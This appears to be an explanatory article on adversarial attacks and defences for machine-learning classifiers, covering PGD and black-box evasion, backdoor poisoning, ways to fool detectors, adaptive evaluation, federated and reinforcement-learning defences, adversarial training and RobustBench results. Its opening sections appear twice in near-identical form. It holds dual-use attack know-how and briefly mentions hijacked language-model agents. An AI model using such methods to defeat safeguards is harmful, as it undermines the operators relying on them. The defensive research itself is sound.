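# Detecting and mitigating adversarial attacks on machine learning models, with federated and reinforcement learning as defences

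## How adversarial attacks work and how defences are tested

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are fitted to example data during training. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which label inputs such as images or emails. An adversarial attack causes a model to make errors that help the attacker. For example, a spam filter might let spam through, or a face-recognition system might accept the wrong person.

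*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces research on adversarial attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and demonstrations against simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks. The literature then grew very fast, with more than 11,000 papers added between 2021 and July 2024.

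### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example, for a classifier f and an input x with true label y, as an input x′ that is close to x by some measure of distance and that f misclassifies. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, so that f(x′) ≠ y. It is targeted if the attacker needs a particular wrong label t, so that f(x′) = t.

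A poisoning attack corrupts the data or updates from which a model learns. The attacker might insert mislabelled examples into a training set or tamper with the model's parameters directly. Some poisoning lowers the model's accuracy overall, which its operators will probably notice. Other poisoning changes the output only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is an association, planted by poisoning, between a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and a label the attacker chooses. The model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger.

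Poisoning requires some control over training. Vassilev and colleagues consider it hard to mount in practice, but they list real cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of conversation with Twitter users, and around the same time attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam classifier. Both systems kept learning from messages from the public, so anyone who could send a message could supply training data.

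### Budgets, access and accuracy

The perturbation budget, written ε, sets how close to the original input x an adversarial input must stay. It is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm (a rule for the size of a list of numbers). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Image files commonly store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can therefore change every pixel value by up to 8 on the original scale, which people often don't notice.

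The perturbation budget makes results comparable and stands in for the condition that a person would still give the altered input its original label, but real attackers do not have to stay within it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A defence can do well within a small L∞ budget and still offer no protection against attacks like these.

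Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a given attack and budget. If a model labels 9,400 of 10,000 test images correctly, and still labels 5,200 of those correctly under attack, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 52%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal within the stated limits. If the attacker tries only the images that the model originally labelled correctly, this rate is 4,200 out of 9,400, or about 45%. Papers do not all use the same denominator, so robust accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%.

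Results also depend on how much access the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of a commercial service can. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box access is often unrealistic, but researchers assume it to test the system against the worst case.

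### From the gradient to the attack

A loss function L(x, y) measures how far the model's output for an input x is from the true label y. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. An attacker can use the same loss function but hold the parameters fixed and adjust the input to make the loss large.

Write the change to the input as δ and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: a list with one entry per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For small changes,

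L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

where d is the number of pixel values. Under an L∞ budget each δⱼ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, independently of the others. The attacker therefore maximises the sum one term at a time: push the value up by the full ε where gⱼ is positive, and down by the full ε where it is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack:

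x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That sum has one term for each pixel value in the image, so even a small ε can raise the loss a lot.

A linear classifier shows it exactly. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a model that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means the correct class. Let every weight have size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 8/255. Moving one value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006, which is negligible. Doing so for all 3,072 values lowers it by about 1.93. An image with a comfortable clean score of +1.5 ends at about −0.43, and the model gets it wrong. (Values already at pure black or white cannot move further in that direction, so 1.93 is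 the most the attacker can hope for.)

Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.035, some 55 times less than the attack does, because the contributions mostly cancel when the direction of each change is random. A model can therefore look very stable under ordinary noise and still misclassify an input after an adversarial change no larger than that noise. The result also depends on the budget ε. At 6/255 the attacker can lower the score only to about +0.05, which leaves the label unchanged, but 7/255 is enough to flip it, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the budget is reported with it.

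For a linear model the single step is the best possible attack. A neural network is not linear: its gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that raises the loss at x may lower it a short way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. As Tramèr and colleagues set it out, the attack begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

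xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

where ∇L(xᵢ, y) is the gradient at the current point, α is the step size and Proj returns the point to the permitted region if the step has left it. For the L∞ norm the projection simply clips each value to within ε of the original. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, for example, a pixel value that starts from the original and always moves the same way reaches its limit after four steps and stays there, while others may turn back as the gradient changes sign. For the L2 norm the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to unit length. The name speaks of descent although the loss here goes up; the procedure is the same apart from the sign.

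PGD searches for the perturbation that maximises the loss within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner's attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, by maximising the loss minus λ times the perturbation's size and searching over the penalty weight λ. Testers can use them to measure how large a perturbation an attack needs, rather than how often it succeeds within a given budget.

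These attacks all need the gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the scores change. The naive method changes one value at a time in both directions, which takes 6,144 queries to estimate a single gradient for the 3,072-value image. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can still trace the boundary between two classes by sending inputs on either side of it. With few or no queries, an attacker can also train a substitute model, use full access to it to create adversarial examples, and send those to the real target. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, apparently because different models learn similar boundaries, so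 keeping the parameters secret makes attacks harder but does not remove the threat.

### Detecting an attack and withstanding it

A defence can aim to detect adversarial inputs and reject or flag them, or to mitigate the attack by giving the correct answer despite the alteration. A bank that detects a doctored cheque can send it to a clerk, but detection is less useful to a car approaching a doctored road sign, because the car still has to decide whether to stop.

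Mitigations are measured by clean and robust accuracy, whereas detectors are measured by their detection rate and their false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs they flag. False positives can make a detector unusable in practice. At one million clean inputs a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms. To succeed against a classifier with a detector, an adversarial example must get the wrong label and also pass as normal.

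Fooling both a detector and the classifier it protects is often not much harder than fooling the classifier alone. Tramèr and colleagues found one method effective against many detectors. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and alters the input until its representation at some inner layer of the network matches that of the ordinary image. A detector that reads those inner values then has little basis for telling the two apart. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so detection offers no easy way around the problem of robust classification.

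### Why the attacker must know the defence

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the search missed the ones that do. The failure alone doesn't show which. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. A defence that only disrupts the standard attacks can score as well as one that removes the weakness, until someone tests it with an attack designed to get around that disruption.

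A defence should therefore be tested against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of that defence. Knowing the defence is partly separate from having access to the model's parameters. For example, an attacker who can only send queries may still know that a service compares each query with earlier ones, and plan accordingly.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that designers tested nearly all new defences adaptively by 2020, up from one third in 2018 and close to zero in 2017. To find out whether such defences were robust, they selected thirteen from recent editions of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a distinct idea. The designers of all thirteen claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every one, cutting accuracy substantially below the published figures and in most cases to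 that of a baseline model. They contacted the designers of each defence, and all acknowledged that the attacks worked except one group, which did not reply.

The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones in the original papers. Designers tended to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what attack their own defence required. Others maximised a loss function that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect search would have ended at an input the model still labelled correctly. Some defences had many parts but relied on only one or two, so attacking those was enough to break them.

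k-Winners Take All, one of the thirteen defences, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient gives PGD no useful direction to follow. Researchers call this condition obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples may still exist, though, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that black-box methods, which need no gradient, sometimes work better on such functions even when the attacker has full access to the model.

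The thirteen defences were picked for variety rather than at random, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the field. Tramèr and colleagues fixed their list before they knew the outcomes and reported every case, so they did not pick defences for being easy to break. They do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless; some version of one might help, but its designers would have to show that it does. I find it hard to dismiss their finding that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, from which they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive evaluation.

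## How adversarial attacks work and how defences are tested

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training fits to example data. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input such as an image or an email and return a label. An adversarial attack causes a model to make a mistake that suits the attacker, such as when a spam filter lets spam through or a face-recognition system accepts the wrong person.

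The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the subject to theoretical work in 1988 and demonstrations against simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. The literature then grew very fast, with more than 11,000 papers produced from 2021 to mid-2024.

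### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a model that is already trained. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to x by some measure of distance and that f labels wrongly. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, so that f(x′) ≠ y, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular label t, so that f(x′) = t.

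A poisoning attack corrupts the data or updates from which a model learns. The attacker might insert mislabelled examples into a training set or tamper with the model's parameters directly. Some poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, which its operators will probably notice. Other poisoning changes the output only on a few chosen inputs. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is an association between a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and a label the attacker chose. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger.

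Poisoning requires some control over training, and Vassilev and colleagues consider it hard to mount in practice, though they list real cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of conversation with Twitter users, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt Google's spam classifier. Both systems kept learning from messages from the public, so anyone who could send a message could supply training data.

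### Budgets, access and accuracy

The perturbation budget, written ε, defines "close to x" by limiting how much the attacker may change the input, as measured by a stated norm (a rule for the size of a list of numbers). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Image files commonly store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 in the L∞ norm therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 on the original scale, which people often fail to notice.

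The budget is a convenient approximation of the condition that a person would still give the altered input its original label. It also makes results comparable, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A defence that does well within a small L∞ budget may not help against someone wearing a mask.

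A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a specified attack with a given budget. If a model labels 9,400 of 10,000 test images correctly, and still labels 5,200 of those correctly under attack, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 52%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal within the stated limits. If the attacker tries only the images that the model originally labelled correctly, the success rate in this example is 4,200 out of 9,400, or about 45%. Robust accuracy and attack success rate therefore need not add up to 100%, and readers have to check what each paper divides by.

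Results also depend on what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of a commercial service can. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box access is often unrealistic, but researchers assume it anyway to test the system against the worst case.

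### From the gradient to the attack

Training uses a loss function L(x, y), whose value grows as the model's output for input x moves away from the true label y. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same loss function but hold the parameters fixed and adjust the input to increase the loss.

Write the change to the input as δ and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: a list with one entry per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For small changes,

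L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

where d is the number of pixel values. Under an L∞ budget each δⱼ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, independently of the others. The attacker therefore maximises the sum one term at a time: push the value up by the full ε where gⱼ is positive, and down by the full ε where it is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack:

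x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That sum has one term for each pixel value in the image, so small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large rise in the loss.

A linear classifier shows it exactly. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a model that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means the correct class. Let every weight have size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 8/255. Moving one value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006, which is negligible. Doing so for all 3,072 values lowers it by about 1.93. An image with a comfortable clean score of +1.5 ends at about −0.43, and the model gets it wrong. (Values already at pure black or white cannot move further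 in that direction, so 1.93 is the most the attacker can hope for.)

Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.035, some 55 times less than the attack, because the changes have random directions and their contributions mostly cancel. A model can therefore look very stable under ordinary noise and still misclassify an input after an adversarial change no larger than that noise. The outcome also depends heavily on the budget ε, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the budget is reported with it. In this example, an attacker with a budget of 6/255 can lower the score only to about +0.05, which leaves the label unchanged, but a budget of 7/255 is enough to flip it.

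For a linear model the single step is the best possible attack. A neural network is not linear: its gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that raises the loss at x may lower it a short way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. As Tramèr and colleagues set it out, the attack begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

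xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

where ∇L(xᵢ, y) is the gradient at the current point, α is the step size and Proj returns the point to the permitted region if the step has left it. For the L∞ norm the projection simply clips each value to within ε of the original. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, for example, a pixel value that starts from the original and always moves the same way reaches its limit after four steps and stays there, while others may turn back as the gradient changes sign. For the L2 norm the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to unit length. The name speaks of descent although the loss here goes up; the procedure is the same apart from the sign.

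PGD searches for the perturbation that produces the largest loss within a fixed size budget. Carlini and Wagner's attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, by maximising the loss minus λ times the perturbation's size and trying different values of λ. A tester can use them to measure how large a perturbation an attack needs, rather than how often it succeeds within a given budget.

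These attacks need the gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the scores change. Changing one value at a time in both directions takes 6,144 queries to estimate a single gradient for the 3,072-value image, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can still trace the boundary between two classes by sending inputs on either side of it. With few or no queries, the attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and send the resulting inputs to the real target. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, apparently because different models learn similar boundaries, so keeping the parameters secret makes attacks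 harder but does not remove the threat.

### Detecting an attack and withstanding it

Detection means identifying an adversarial input and rejecting or flagging it. Mitigation means giving the correct answer despite the alteration. A bank that detects an altered cheque can send it to a clerk. Detection is less useful to a car approaching an altered road sign, because the car still has to decide whether to stop.

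Mitigations are judged by their clean and robust accuracy. Detectors are judged by their detection rate and their false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs they flag. False positives can make a detector impractical. At one million legitimate inputs a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms. To succeed against a classifier with a detector, an adversarial example must be misclassified and also avoid being flagged.

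Fooling a detector as well as the classifier is often not much harder than fooling the classifier alone. Tramèr and colleagues found one method that works against many detectors. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and alters the input until its representation at some inner layer of the network matches that of the ordinary image. A detector that relies on those inner values then has little basis for telling the two apart. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so detection offers no easy way around the problem of robust classification.

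### Why the attacker must know the defence

When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or there may be many that the search missed. A tester cannot tell which from the failure alone, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack. A defence that only disrupts the search used by standard attacks will score as well as one that removes the weakness, until someone tests it with an attack designed to get around that disruption.

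Tests of a defence must include an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. An attacker can have this knowledge without access to the model's parameters. For example, an attacker who can only send queries may still know that a service compares each query with earlier ones, and plan the attack accordingly.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences whose designers tested them adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether such defences were robust, they selected thirteen from recent editions of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a distinct idea. The designers of all thirteen claimed that their defences withstood white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defence and cut its accuracy substantially below the published figure,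 in most cases to that of a baseline model. They contacted all the designers before submitting the paper. One group did not reply, and the others all acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering whether it suited their own. Many had maximised a loss function that was a poor proxy for a successful attack, so the model might still have correctly labelled even the input that maximised it. Some defences had many parts but depended on only one or two, and attacking those was enough to break the defence.

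One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient gives no useful information, a problem known as obfuscated gradients. PGD follows the gradient, so it can fail to find adversarial examples even when they exist. Tramèr and colleagues point out that black-box methods, which need no gradient, sometimes work better than gradient-based ones in such cases, even when the attacker has full access to the model.

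Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences for variety, not at random, so the result gives no failure rate for the field. They reported every defence on their initial list, not just those that were easy to break. They do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless; some version of one might help, but its designers would have to show it. They also found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and conclude that nobody can automate adaptive evaluation. If they are right, a standard set of attacks can reveal that a defence is weak but cannot establish that it is robust, so confidence in a robustness claim should depend on how hard someone has tried to break the defence.

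### Federated averaging and reinforcement learning

Federated learning trains a shared model from updates that clients send while they keep their own data. The clients might be phones or hospitals. In each round a server sends out the current parameters, every client k trains on its own nₖ examples and returns its new parameters θₖ, and the server combines them. The standard rule, federated averaging, is a weighted mean:

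θ = (n₁/n)·θ₁ + (n₂/n)·θ₂ + … + (n_K/n)·θ_K

where K is the number of clients and n the total number of examples. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and return 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20 for some parameter, the shared model gets 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.29.

Federated learning is usually chosen for privacy or convenience, and the weighted mean it uses to combine client updates does not resist adversarial examples. Researchers have still proposed it as a defence against evasion, with each client training on its own adversarial examples in the hope that the pooled model will be more robust than any client could make alone. Federated learning also exposes training to poisoning, because the server cannot inspect the clients' data and malicious clients can send false updates. Defences against poisoning replace the weighted mean with a rule that limits the damage from those updates.

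Reinforcement learning is a method for learning how to act. At each moment an agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r, a number that scores the result; the action may also change the next state. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the greatest expected total reward,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Proposals to use it against evasion cast the defender of an online model as the agent. The state then summarises recent queries, the actions are ways of answering them, and the reward goes up for correct answers to honest users and down for successful attacks. Against poisoning in federated learning, the action can be the weight that the server gives to each client's update.

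A defender trained with reinforcement learning can adjust to an attacker who also adjusts. But its policy learns from the attackers it faces in training, so a high reward against them shows little about how it would perform against an adaptive attacker who has studied the finished policy. Attackers can also use reinforcement learning, which Vassilev and colleagues mention as a way to copy a private model with fewer queries.

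### What NIST's taxonomies say about the limits

Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of formal proofs on which modern cryptography often rests, which establish security under stated conditions. Without such proofs, engineers adopt most mitigations because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Three defences against evasion have held up: training on adversarial examples, averaging a model's predictions over random noise, and formally verifying the network. Each reduces accuracy on clean inputs or requires more computation, and verification does not yet scale to large networks.

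Vassilev and colleagues are no more optimistic about defences against poisoning. Motivated attackers can get past the aggregation rules meant to protect federated learning, and methods that limit or blur each client's influence help to some extent but usually reduce accuracy. For language models, they cite a finding that if a model has any probability of some undesired behaviour, a prompt exists that will trigger it. They also complain that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers often can't be compared. They conclude that adversarial testing before release is still worthwhile, because it can make an attack require more effort than many attackers will make, and that organisations with much at stake may need other safeguards too.

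In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI (NIST, 2026). It presented the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating, which fits the view in the taxonomy that no fixed defence is likely to stay sufficient.

The 2025 edition has only a short passage on agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model and act on its outputs through tools such as a web browser. It warns that an attacker who hijacks an agent may run code or extract data, and describes the research as being at an early stage. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and their mitigations, and adds a separate index of attacks on agents. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI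 Incident-Response Road Map*.) The announcement does not name particular attacks or defences, and the draft may change because NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026.

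## Adversarial training and randomized smoothing

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Randomized smoothing means adding random noise to many copies of an input and returning the label that the model gives most often. Vassilev and colleagues consider both to be among the few defences against evasion that have held up. Adversarial training is among them because it has withstood strong attacks for years, although it usually comes without a proof of robustness. Randomized smoothing has such a proof, but only for small changes of one kind.

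### The min-max objective

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data. Madry and colleagues put the attacker inside that average, so that each example counts with the largest loss that any permitted change to it could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and E is the average over examples (x, y). The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack returns.

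Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat and truck, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. With the settings now usual for it, one training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, often 1,024 or 2,048 at a time.
2. Add a random change to each image, within ±8/255 for every pixel value.
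3. Hold the parameters fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each image, with a step size of 2/255.
4. Hold the altered images fixed, measure the loss on them against the original labels, and compute its gradient with respect to the parameters.
5. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient and discard the altered images.

Adversarial training attacks each image again whenever it reappears in training, because the model's parameters have changed since the last attack. If the adversarial examples were fixed, the model would learn to handle those, but a new attack would find others. Any attack method can generate the examples, including one guided by a learned policy. Federated adversarial training distributes these steps across many clients.

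Step 4 treats the altered image as a constant, although the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, under mild conditions, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient taken at the point where the maximum lies. The gradient in step 4 is therefore exact if step 3 finds the true maximum. PGD only approximates this maximum, and training with a much weaker attack will teach the model to resist the wrong images.

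### AutoAttack and RobustBench

To compare defences, researchers need to attack them all equally hard. The usual tool is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one needs only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a designer can't weaken it by accident. Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD alone. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

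RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, leaves out defences that use randomness or run an optimisation when they classify an input. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, explain that adaptive attacks frequently break these defences and that testing them properly takes more care and money. Almost all the highest-ranked models therefore use some form of adversarial training.

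AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks that does not adapt to the defence being tested. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each model, and ranks models by that figure. MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a network's inner values, shows why. Adding it to a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that replaced the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

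Other entries' accuracy fell further. One network that used differential equations as a layer dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also tried adversarial images generated on the network it was built from. k-Winners Take All, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented, has an accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a longer search. The two columns mostly agree for plain adversarially trained networks, which is decent evidence that their robustness does not come from hindering the attack's search.

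### From 44% to about 74% on CIFAR-10

The table lists robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, starting with Madry and colleagues' network. The figures are the lowest known values from RobustBench, except in the last row, which gives the designers' own AutoAttack result.

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/a | Standard training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
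| 2019 | Extra real images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra real images, larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, still larger network (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, 50 million synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

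In April 2026 the 2024 network still led the RobustBench leaderboard. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the list dates from 2024, so the list may be behind the field. The April 2026 list did not include the vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which leads the 2024 network by 126 test images out of 10,000. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information across them, whereas most earlier leaders were WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks.

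Much of the rise came from extra training data. On RobustBench, no network trained only on CIFAR-10's own images exceeds 58.09% robust accuracy, so seven years of better losses, architectures and training schedules added about 14 points to the 2017 result. In the cleanest comparison, between two entries with the same architecture from one 2020 paper, extra real images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

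Extra data helps because adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a small network whose robust accuracy on the test set peaks just after the trainer first lowers the learning rate, then falls significantly as training continues. The training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable, so a trainer who watches only those two won't notice the overfitting. One remedy is to keep the parameters from the peak. Huang and colleagues consider the most effective remedy so far to be generating large numbers of new images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures step by step.

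The diffusion model can be trained on CIFAR-10 alone. This adds no new photographs, but the classifier is trained on fresh images throughout, so it has less chance to memorise them. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by varying the share of synthetic images. A vision transformer trained only on CIFAR-10's real images reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. Other networks would probably gain less, because vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data and Wu and colleagues did not stop training at peak accuracy.

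The quality of the images matters as well as the quantity. Two RobustBench models use the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture. The 2021 model was trained on 100 million synthetic images and has a robust accuracy of 63.38%, while the 2023 model was trained on 20 million from a better generator and has 67.31%. Their training methods also differed in other ways, so the generator may not account for the whole difference.

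Wu and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of their larger transformer from 72.17% to 74.97% by training it for 10,000 passes over the data instead of 2,000.

### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved simply because nobody had used enough compute. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used:

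L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula predicted the losses well on two datasets they had left out of the fit.

According to the law, the previous best network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using more images and the same training compute. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their network with 73.71% robust accuracy used more training compute, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

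The same law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the compute of the study's best network. This estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude from one family of architectures, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Still, the slow progress since then is broadly consistent with the prediction.

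Human errors help explain why the predicted ceiling is 90% and not 100%. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 adversarial test images that the team's best network got wrong, and the people got many of them wrong too. By the study's criteria, 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of their original class, and some of those clearly showed a different one. If people labelled all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

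The sample was small, with only three participants, all from the team that built the network. The finding is still a problem for the benchmark, because a budget of 8/255 is supposed to keep the original label valid. It evidently doesn't always do so on images this small, particularly when the attacked network is robust and only a change that resembles another object will fool it.

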